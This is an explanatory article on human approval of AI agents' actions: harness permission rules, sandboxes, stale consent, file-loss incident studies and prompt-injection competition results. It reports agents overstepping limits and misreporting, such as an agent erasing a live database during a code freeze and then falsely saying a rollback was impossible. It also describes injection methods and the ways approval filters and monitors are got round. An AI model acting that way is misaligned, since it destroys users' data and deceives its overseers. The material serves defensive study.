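# Human approval of AI agents' actions: what it prevents, what it costs and why reviewers miss prompt injections

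## What is human approval of an AI agent's actions?

Human approval is a safeguard for AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools such as a command line, a folder of files, a mail account or a web browser. Before the software around the model carries out an action, it pauses and shows the action to a person, who allows or refuses it. The message showing the action is called an approval request, and the person who answers it is the reviewer, usually the same person who set the task. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this safeguard in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

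A chatbot without tools needs no approval step, because the user carries out every action. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the model listing the steps and the user opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. This is slow, but it gives the user a chance to notice a bad action. Tools let an agent act without the user, which removes this accidental check. Approval requests restore it for selected actions.

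### The agent loop, and how an injection enters it

The model itself only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, runs tools based on that text and can pause them. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and its arguments (such as a file name or a recipient) in a structured format that the harness can read without guesswork. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source harness for personal agents, describes the usual cycle. The model writes brief reasoning and picks an action, then the harness runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. The cycle repeats until the model judges that the task is complete or that it cannot proceed.

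*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies approval screens using the example of an assistant with access to a company's files and mail. The user tells the assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". It starts with routine steps, listing the folder and opening invoices one at a time. Then it opens a note from a vendor containing instructions that an attacker planted for the model to find. The assistant follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then proposes to send to the auditor.

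This is prompt injection, in which text planted in content the agent reads steers it away from its user's task. It works because the model receives the user's request and the vendor's note as one stretch of text. Programmers addressed a similar weakness in databases with parameterized queries, which keep a command separate from the data it works on. Language models have no equivalent, according to Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a software vendor's summary of security guidance.

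The proposed send passes every obvious check. The user permitted the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The send is a violation because of where the file's contents came from, given what the user said at the start. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, a forbidden outcome completed by a step that looks permitted on its own. A local violation is visible in the call itself, such as a transfer to a recipient whom the user has ruled out.

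The same send could happen without an attacker. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, includes badly written prompts and poor model performance alongside injection among the triggers of damaging actions. Zhu and colleagues describe how a harness may compress the earlier history of a long task into a summary, and how a poor summary can drop a constraint that the user stated early on. If "summary totals only" disappeared that way, the assistant could propose sending the raw rows without having opened the vendor's note, and the reviewer would see the same screen.

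### The pause, step by step

Symfony's *Human in the Loop*, a guide for developers who use the Symfony web framework, shows the mechanism in a few dozen lines of code. With the invoices, the model writes a call that names the sending tool, the file and the auditor's address. Before running the call, the harness raises an event, and any code listening for that event receives the tool's name and arguments. Nothing has left the company yet. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only when a forbidden effect takes place, so by their standard, refusing the call at this point defeats this send completely.

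The listening code then applies a policy that allows the call, denies it, or asks the user. If it asks, the user sees the tool's name and arguments, and the harness waits for an answer. In Symfony's command-line version, anything other than "y" counts as a refusal, including an empty line. In a web application, the pending request can stay in a database until the user answers it.

If the reviewer approves the call, the harness runs it and the model reads the result. If the reviewer refuses, the tool does not run, and the model gets the reason for the refusal instead of a result. The loop then continues, and the assistant might build a new file with totals only or ask what was wrong. It might also propose another way to do the same thing, because refusing one call does not remove the vendor's note from the text the model reads.

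The policy determines how much the reviewer sees, and it is easy to get wrong. Symfony's sample policy lets a tool run without asking if its name contains a word such as "read", "get" or "list". The code looks for those letters anywhere in the name, so a tool called delete_thread would run without approval because "thread" contains "read". This is tutorial code and shouldn't be used to judge the framework, but it shows how one line of code can incorrectly implement a sensible-sounding rule, such as letting the agent read and asking about the rest. The guide also adds "always" and "never" to the possible answers. Answering "always" creates an allow rule, a saved setting that lets a class of actions run without asking. Some products also offer a bypass mode, in which the agent runs with no approval requests.

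It also matters whether the model or the harness starts the pause. The harness that Zhu and colleagues built supports both questions from the model to the user and compulsory authorization for high-risk tool calls. The two may look much alike on the screen, but an injection may already be steering the model when it decides whether to ask, whereas a harness with a fixed rule holds the call whatever the model has written. Zhu and colleagues want the checkpoint in the runtime, the layer that executes every action. They consider permissions attached to individual tools or applications insufficient, because an agent's sequence of actions is determined only as it runs.

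### Where in the work a person can step in

The request to send report.csv concerns a single call. A person can also step in earlier or later, and sees different information about the work at each point.

The earliest point at which a user can give approval is before the agent starts, when it writes out a plan for the user to accept or correct. In the invoice example, the plan would be to open the invoices, compute the totals and mail them to the auditor. This would look fine to the user, and it would be accurate, because the assistant has not yet opened the vendor's note. Approving a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstanding of the task, but it doesn't stop an injection that arrives later unless the harness then restricts the agent to the plan.

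Requests to approve single commands and API calls (an API is the interface through which one program uses another) come during the work. They show the exact action just before it takes effect, usually with little of the history behind it. For file edits, a harness can instead show a diff, which lists the lines the edit would remove and add. If the assistant had needed permission to write report.csv, a diff would have shown raw invoice rows going into the file, the only point in the episode when the problem is plainly visible. Many people would not see that diff, because they let agents write freely inside a working folder and save their attention for actions that reach outside it.

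An agent in a browser acts by clicking and typing, and a reviewer can't tell what a click will do from its position on the page. The approval request therefore has to describe the effect, such as a purchase at a given price or a message to a given person. The agent usually asks just before the step that commits the user and takes the earlier steps without asking. On some websites this is too late to protect private data, because a page can transmit what the agent types into a form before the agent submits it.

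The last point at which a person can approve an agent's work is after it is finished. A coding agent often works on a separate copy of a program, and a developer reads the whole diff before merging it into the main version. The developer sees more of the result than at any earlier point and can run tests on it. But the commands that the agent ran along the way have already taken effect. If a planted instruction had made the agent upload a password file, the review would come too late to prevent it, and the diff might not show the upload.

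Wang and colleagues distinguish approval from two things a person can do in advance, which are writing policies that require or forbid behaviour and setting boundaries on which folders, services and networks the agent can reach. In practice the three overlap, because boundaries determine which actions are possible and policies determine which of those the agent must ask about.

### How to score a reviewer

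Two rates describe how well a reviewer, or an approval screen, does the job:

$$\text{unsafe approval rate}=\frac{\text{dangerous requests approved}}{\text{all dangerous requests}}$$

$$\text{legitimate approval rate}=\frac{\text{harmless requests approved}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

The first should be low and the second high. Hossain and colleagues report them as a pair because a screen can lower the unsafe approval rate by making people reject everything. A reviewer who refuses every request scores 0% on both rates, and the agent gets nothing done. One who approves everything scores 100% on both, and one who tosses a coin scores about 50%. The gap between the rates is about zero in all three cases, as it should be, because none of these reviewers can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one.

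Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor measure of a reviewer when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 without reading them is 99.5% accurate but stops none of the dangerous ones. A legitimate approval rate of 90% is also worse than it sounds, because the reviewer refuses about 100 harmless requests in that batch to stop at most 5 dangerous ones.

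To measure either rate, an experimenter must also define beforehand what the user authorized, because the action alone does not determine whether a request is dangerous. Sending raw invoice rows to the auditor would be harmless if the user had asked for full records.

### What current guidance asks for

OWASP maintains two relevant lists, neither of them binding. The first covers applications built on language models, and OWASP (2026) published its current edition in August 2026. Prompt injection ranks first. "Excessive agency", the entry about systems with too much power to act, rose from sixth place to third, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A vote among practitioners makes up three-quarters of the ranking's weight, and recorded incidents make up the rest. Invicti reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incidents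 alone. The list's compilers attribute this to defenders' existing efforts against it.

OWASP's 2025 text on excessive agency recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before they happen. The check can be built into the tool, such as the posting function of a social media application, or into a separate downstream system. OWASP describes a case similar to the invoice example, in which a malicious email leads a mail assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. It offers three remedies: a mail tool that can only read, a login with read-only rights, and a user who reviews each draft and presses "send". Only the third relies on human judgment. Superblocks reports that the prompt injection entry in the 2026 edition also lists human approval of consequential actions, along with tighter limits on tools.

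The second list, released in December 2025 and still the current edition, covers agents (OWASP, 2025). Its first entry is goal hijack, in which hidden instructions redirect an agent. Aikido, a security company, includes human approval of high-impact actions and of changes to the agent's goal in its summary of the remedies. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) reports, on the ninth entry, that "confident, polished explanations" had misled human operators into approving harmful actions. OWASP thus recommends approval but also ranks the manipulation of approvers among the ten main risks of agents.

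The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Under its current revision, dated 28 July 2026, there "SHOULD always" be a human in the loop who can deny tool calls, and applications should make clear which tools they expose to the model (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation rather than a requirement, so an application can omit the human and still conform. An application can also follow the recommendation without asking the human about each call, as long as the human is able to deny calls, and the protocol prescribes no particular interface.

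Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too much), override the output and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. The exception is remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, apart from certain police and border uses. High-risk systems include those for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products that EU law already regulates. The article therefore covers few of the agents described here, and an assistant that reconciles invoices would normally fall outside it. The duties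 do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

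## What does an approval authorise?

OWASP and the Model Context Protocol recommend human approval, but they leave each harness's developers to decide which calls need it and what an approval covers. Products differ on both. A person who approves one command may also be allowing a script they have never opened to run, or allowing every similar command from then on.

### How a harness decides whether to ask

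Coding agents need detailed rules because they run programs on the user's own computer, with the user's own access rights. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared six of them and found three kinds of guardrail: policies on built-in tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes. ("YOLO", short for "you only live once", is a nickname for bypass mode.)

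A built-in tool is one that the harness itself implements, such as a tool for reading or editing files. Each call to a file tool names the file, so the harness can allow edits inside the project folder and request approval for edits anywhere else. The shell is the command line through which an agent can start any program on the machine. The harness has much less information about a shell command, because it receives only a line of text and must decide from that whether to run it.

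Users adjust these judgments by writing rules. Anthropic specifies that the harness of Claude Code, its coding agent, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first rule that matches applies, even if a later one is more specific. Suppose a user denies every command that starts with "aws", the tool for Amazon's cloud, but allows the one command that lists stored files. The harness still blocks the listing command, because the deny rule matches first.

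According to Anthropic, its kit for building other agents applies these rules to a call in six steps: the developer's own checks, the deny rules, the ask rules, the session's permission mode, the allow rules, and finally a function that can ask a person to decide. The person sees the call if an ask rule matches it or if no earlier step has settled it.

Docker's *Permissions*, which covers the company's agent software, instead places allow rules ahead of ask rules. If a user allowed a whole tool and then wrote an ask rule for its one dangerous use, Claude Code would ask about that use, but Docker's software would run it without asking.

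Filters for the shell are harder to get right than rules for built-in tools. Claude Code splits a combined command into its parts and requires permission for each part, while a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches. Even in Manual mode, which is meant for reviewing every action, it runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks. Some other harnesses have over a hundred default patterns, and Zhong and colleagues counted about 5,600 lines of code in the filter for Microsoft's VS Code Copilot.

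All of these filters compare text, but the same program can be started in many ways. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule for the shell covers the form of the command Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules about files have a similar gap, because Claude Code applies them to its built-in tools and to common shell commands that read or write files, but not to a script that opens the files itself.

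In a sandbox, the operating system restricts what a running program can do, whatever the text of the command that started it. Claude Code has a sandbox that the user has to turn on, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes its defaults. Commands can write only inside the working folder, and the harness prompts the user before a command contacts a new internet domain. Commands can still read most files on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks those files.

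Sandboxes also break legitimate work, such as a test suite that needs a file elsewhere on the machine. Claude may then propose rerunning the failed command outside the sandbox, which requires approval under the ordinary rules. This request is awkward to judge because the reviewer sees a stalled task and a way to continue it, but approving removes the sandbox's limits for that command. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests of this kind lead users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

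Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox by default, and the sandbox largely determines when the agent asks for approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual setting lets Codex edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but turns off network access. Codex asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. OpenAI recommends this setting for folders under version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files, and a read-only setting for other folders.

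The table compares the default behaviour of six agents. The entries for Claude Code and Codex come from their makers' 2026 documentation. The other four come from Zhong and colleagues' comparison, in which the two middle columns cover only built-in file tools. Those four products may have changed since then.

| Agent | Edits inside the project | Access outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
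|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (auto mode) | Runs them | Asks the user about the first read; a second model reviews writes | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Codex | Runs them | Asks before edits | On, with a request to go beyond it |
| Cursor | Runs them | Runs it | On, with a fallback request |
| OpenCode | Runs them | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Off unless the user turns it on |
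| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | Off unless the user turns it on |

A year ago, Claude Code started in Manual mode, in which it asks before most file edits, shell commands and uses of the network. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, and a classifier (a second model that allows or blocks actions) reviews most of what the user used to review. Claude Code still asks the user for approval when an ask rule requires it.

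### Pauses that depend on the model

The harness enforces the rules above. People also set limits by telling the agent things like "don't push this" or "check with me before you delete anything". These instructions don't change what the harness permits, so the limits hold only if the model follows them.

*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent permissions, describes a July 2025 case in which an agent broke a code freeze, an instruction that nothing should change. A user was building an application with the agent of Replit, an online programming service, and had repeatedly declared the freeze. On the ninth day, the agent ran a destructive database command on the live system and erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then reported that a rollback was impossible, but this was false and the data was restored. The freeze existed only in the conversation,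 while the agent's login gave it access to both the test and live databases. A deny rule for the command or a login restricted to the test database could have prevented the loss even if the model ignored the freeze.

Adding a second model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Claude Code's classifier checks the conversation for limits the user has stated and blocks actions that break them. However, it rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit is lost if the harness drops the message stating it while compressing the conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

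Researchers can measure how reliably a model asks for confirmation by checking the records of its runs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) defines a run as "effect-safe" if every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed, the model repeats no write that would duplicate something (such as an order or an email), and it reads the current state before each change. A model with a good score could still skip the question next time, because the score only describes past behaviour.

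*LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a system in which the software around the model, not the model itself, records what the user has confirmed. The software checks each tool call against this record before the tool runs. An injected note claiming that the user has already agreed doesn't affect the check, even if it misleads the model.

Users can't always tell from the screen which kind of pause they have. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak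 evidence about the cause. Michael and Roesner found no way to stop this except by revoking access to the tool.

ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail there without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed permission for the same access. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users who granted access to a folder could not revoke it during that session, and the session still had access when they reopened it later. Both products are closed and change often, so these faults may be gone by now.

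Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 permission systems, most of them from research papers. They looked for three properties:

- Twelve systems enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgment.
- Twelve spare the user from writing detailed rules, for example by accepting ordinary language or predicting the rules from the task.
- Eleven state their rules in a formal language that leaves less room for misreading.

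No system has all three properties. Only six of the 21 surveyed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, but most of the five commercial agents do. Four of the commercial agents also ask the user to make decisions at least some of the time, compared with three of the surveyed systems.

### What a "yes" lets through

Even when the harness enforces a pause, the reviewer may see very little of what will happen. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to run "cargo build", the standard command for building a Rust program. One of the project's outside libraries is malicious. Building the program runs a script from that library, which reads the user's SSH key (a file that gives access to other computers) and changes the user's shell settings. The approval request shows a routine build command, so a reviewer could read it carefully and find nothing wrong.

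Running a setup script raises the same difficulty, since the command names a file whose contents determine what happens. Very long commands can be just as hard to judge. In another of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex requested approval for a shell script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option would have approved later edits as well as the one-word change.

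Saved allow rules widen an approval over time. If a user of Claude Code answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command, the harness saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository (the project's version-controlled folder). For "npm test", which runs a JavaScript project's tests, the rule covers every command that begins with those words. But files in the project define what the tests do, so an agent that can edit those files can change what the command runs, and the rule would still match.

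A rule for an interpreter is broader still, because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python", for example, permits almost anything the user's account can do. Anthropic classes such rules as granting arbitrary code execution. Claude Code suspends them, along with blanket rules for the shell, when a session enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves. They therefore apply in Manual mode, where users may well believe they are reviewing every action.

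Anthropic has put some limits on saved permissions. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only if the request can show everything the new rule would allow, and permission to edit files ends with the session. This helps keep reviewers from approving parts of a rule they can't see, but they still have to know what a program like Python can do.

An answer can also change how the harness treats later actions. When Claude Code presents a finished plan, one of the options approves the plan and switches to auto mode. If the user launched the session with bypass mode available, that option turns off further requests instead. The on-screen wording makes this clear, but the user has to agree to the plan and decide on later supervision in a single choice. A fault in versions before 2.1.235 was less visible. A user who pressed Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a proposed file edit approved such edits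 for the rest of the session, and Claude Code discarded the comment.

### 290 reports of lost and leaked files

To study these weaknesses in practice, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. The reports covered 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels and refined their definitions.

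The collection contains 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. Zhong and colleagues assessed the damage in the 207 reports of incidents and demonstrations. In 42% of them, the harm reached beyond the project to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Among the reports that made the outcome clear, 40% described unrecoverable harm, with everything lost in 23% and part of it in 17%. Tiny details caused some of the accidents. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the shell reads an unquoted tilde as that folder.

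They then looked for causes in all 290 reports. The table shows those that bear on approval, and one report can have several.

| Contributing cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model ignored an instruction | 38 |
| The harness shortened the conversation and the instruction was lost | 28 |
| The model followed a prompt injection | 21 |
| The shell got around a policy on built-in tools | 77 |
| A filter read the command's text and missed its effect | 52 |
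| The user had let actions run without approval | 80 |
| The approval request did not make the effect clear | 31 |

Ignored or lost instructions played a part in 56 reports. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in the text it receives.

The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to the harm in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned approval requests off. Requests might not have prevented the harm, because many would have shown only a command like "cargo build". Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to allow everything. They built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them.

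These counts can't show how often approval works, because people have more reason to post about losing a home folder than about refusing a dangerous command. The study also has no figure for how many agent sessions ended without trouble, so its percentages describe the reported cases and not the risk of using an agent.

### When the effect changes after approval

The content of an action can also change after a reviewer approves it. Suppose the reviewer in the invoice example opens report.csv, finds only totals and approves the send. If the assistant rewrites the file before the harness sends it, the reviewer will not have seen what is sent, even though the tool, address and file name still match the approval.

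*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. It can arise without any attacker. An email to a mailing list goes to everyone on the list when it is sent, including people who joined after the approval. A command that deletes all records matching a condition may delete more records when it runs than it would have at approval. A name like "latest backup" may later refer to a different file, and an argument the model left blank takes whatever default applies when the command runs.

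One remedy is to make each approval very narrow. The UT Austin lecture has students store each approval with the approver's identity, a 15-minute expiry time, a number that works only once and a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the exact action). Just before acting, the program checks that the facts the approver relied on still hold. If they don't, it stops and prepares a new request. LEANGUARD likewise ties a confirmation to one exact proposal and one recorded version of the relevant data, and accepts it only once.

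Strict checks can block safe actions, because many changes are harmless. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has read that a data snapshot passed validation and can be used. An audit entry then changes the snapshot's version number without affecting whether it is fit for use. A failed validation would also change the version number, but it would make using the snapshot unsafe. A harness that compares version numbers stops the agent in both cases, while one that checks whether the snapshot is still fit for use stops it only after a failed validation.

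EffectGuard, the system proposed in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, takes a similar approach to approvals. It first performs a dry run, which works out what the action would do without doing it. The user sees the resulting effects, such as the actual recipients of an email, and approves those. Immediately before execution, EffectGuard works out the effects again and lets the action proceed only if

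$$E_{\text{run}} \subseteq E_{\text{approved}}$$

Here $E_{\text{approved}}$ is the set of effects the user accepted and $E_{\text{run}}$ is the set about to happen. If someone has left the mailing list since the approval, the email can still go out, because every remaining recipient was on the approved list. If someone has joined, the condition fails.

The evaluation used 1,377 valid proposals from language models, in four simulated settings with four designs of tool interface. Ordinary approval, whether it covered a tool, a session or a call's arguments, let an unsafe, broadened effect through in 7.8% of the proposals. EffectGuard let none through and blocked no harmless actions. Locking the approval to a snapshot of the data also let none through, but it blocked some harmless actions. Filling in the arguments fully before asking for approval was possible in only 49.0% of cases, and it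 still failed when a name came to refer to something else or a default changed.

The 7.8% depends on how the simulations changed the data between approval and execution, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Tools that accepted references to be looked up later created many more opportunities for stale consent than tools that required concrete values. This suggests that developers could avoid part of the problem by changing tool interfaces, without a new approval system.

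EffectGuard also relies on the dry run being accurate. An email's recipients are easy to list beforehand, but often the only reliable way to learn what a build script does is to run it in an isolated environment. Even an accurate preview helps only if the reviewer recognizes the problem. If the preview showed raw invoice rows going to the auditor and the reviewer approved it anyway, EffectGuard would let the assistant send them.

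## Which harms can a human approver prevent?

A preview showing raw invoice rows helps only if the reviewer knows that the rows shouldn't be sent. The user knows this because they asked for totals only. Agents often lack such facts, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents.

One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same program. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. A third agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it on an outside service, though the user might have considered the script confidential.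 When a check failed before a deployment, another agent retried with an option that skips the check, a risk that someone responsible for the service might accept only during an outage.

The people involved knew what they had meant, whose job it was, what was confidential and how much risk they would accept. An approval request lets them use that knowledge before the action takes effect.

### Five reasons for keeping people in the decision

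Wang and colleagues argue that agents need this knowledge, and that people must therefore take part in security decisions. They support the argument with a survey of 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026.

| Mechanism | Papers | Production systems (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries on folders, tools and networks | 4 | 16 |
| Approval while the agent works | 5 | 15 |
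| Written policies | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels on data and tools | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | 5 | 0 |

In intent anchoring, software checks the agent's actions against the user's original request without asking the user anything. Wang and colleagues give five reasons why it can't replace people.

Requests are often too vague to show which actions the user would approve. "Fix this bug" leaves most borderline cases open, and "read the file and follow its instructions" authorizes whatever the file contains. Anthropic's experience supports this. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) doesn't mention overwriting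 the shared history.

Users can remove some of this vagueness in advance. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested three models on 100 email threads. Each thread contained one request the user had authorized and one unauthorized request to message an outside contact. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added a sentence saying that outside messages needed their sign-off, GPT-5.4 and Claude stopped sending them, and GPT-5.2 sent them in 12%. The added sentence prevented most of the violations, but the user had to think of it beforehand, and it was itself a request for an approval step.

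Some information is missing altogether, and Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model couldn't supply it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a related argument using an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent sees the same text whether the statement is true or forged. If it pays with probability $p$ on seeing that text, then

$$P(\text{pays}\mid\text{forged})+P(\text{refuses}\mid\text{genuine})=p+(1-p)=1$$

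Making the agent more suspicious lowers one of these error rates and raises the other by the same amount. Only new information can lower both. The result doesn't establish how often an agent faces two situations it can't tell apart, which depends on what it can verify. The agent could get new information by asking the user, requiring cryptographic proof of the sender's identity or checking outside records. The user may not know whether the department head approved the refund either, and would have to find out.

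A yes-or-no request also lets users share little of what they know. Wang and colleagues cite research in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. This supports consulting people, but an answer to a clarifying question gives the agent more information than permission to run a command does.

Another of their reasons is that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model checking it. Developers can make this harder by limiting what the checking model reads. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages and files in which attackers plant instructions. This protection is incomplete because a hijacked agent still writes the tool calls. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's staff also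 found cases in testing where their automated reviewer could be misled. But attackers can deceive people too, so the weakness of model judges is a better reason to add a human check than to rely on a human check alone.

Wang and colleagues also consider it more reliable for users to state what they want than for a model to infer it. This is convincing for a rule that limits reading to one folder, because a program can check every file access against the rule. It is less convincing for approvals, because approving "cargo build", for instance, can also run a malicious script that the user doesn't know about. Wang and colleagues count rules, boundaries and approvals as direct expressions of intent, but only simple rules and boundaries reliably mean what the user thinks they mean.

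Their last reason is the survey itself. They call the 21 systems a natural experiment, in which companies working independently all chose to keep people involved. I don't think a count of features amounts to an experiment, though. An approval prompt takes only a few dozen lines of code, and vendors may have included one because it was easy to add.

 

People also don't always use approval when it is offered. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

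The survey's zero for intent anchoring no longer holds. Wang and colleagues write that no deployed system trusts "an LLM alone" to decide whether an action is safe, but they list CrewAI, a framework for building agents, in their appendix as using a model as a judge. In December 2025, Google described a "user alignment critic" for its Chrome browser, a separate model that checks the agent's actions and is not exposed to untrusted content. Gülen (2025) reported in *Google details security guardrails for Chrome’s new AI agents* that the wider rollout was still to come.

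OpenAI released its automated reviewer for Codex in late April 2026, around the time the survey closed. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the reviewer as a separate agent that replaces manual approval at the edge of the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues say it also takes the user's intent into account. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that by August, a classifier was evaluating actions in Claude Code by default.

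The claim is still partly true because it says "alone". Codex keeps its sandbox, and Claude Code asks the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. But for many individual actions, the model's approval is now final. The five reasons now show only that users have information the software lacks, not that asking before each action is the best way to get it. Anthropic itself says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

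### How many injections lead to a dangerous request

An approver needs to catch an injection only if it gets the agent to propose something harmful. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test of how often this happens, a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

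Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write part of one thing the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. An attempt usually succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out a specified harmful action and a model judged that the agent's final message to the user concealed it.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents using tools such as mail or shopping services were the most vulnerable (4.82%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios used in the main rounds. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so attackers gained by persisting. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, but participants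 saw the models under random names.

The overall rate of attempted harmful actions is more relevant to an approval step, because the pause for approval comes before any message concealing the action. That rate was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1–3% for robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

These rates are higher than an ordinary attacker could expect, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The rates also don't measure how often agents encounter injections. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside documents a day, and one of them each day contains an injection that works 2% of the time. On average, one dangerous request would reach the user every 50 days.

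The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist the same attacks better. In a set of previously successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers can adapt too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model repeatedly rewrite emails to make an assistant send a message that its user hadn't authorized. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, this worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, while the original emails had worked in under 1%. The most common method was to invent an earlier message in which the user gave permission. An assistant has trouble checking such a claim, but the user is best placed to know that it is false.

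Some harmful actions would never trigger an approval request. In one competition scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline. Few people would want their mail assistant to ask before marking a message as read.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, doing more for the user's goal than the user would allow. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. A prompt injection may have redirected it, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. A reviewer can prevent the harm in all four cases by refusing the action, without knowing the cause. A filter that only looks for planted instructions would miss an honest mistake.

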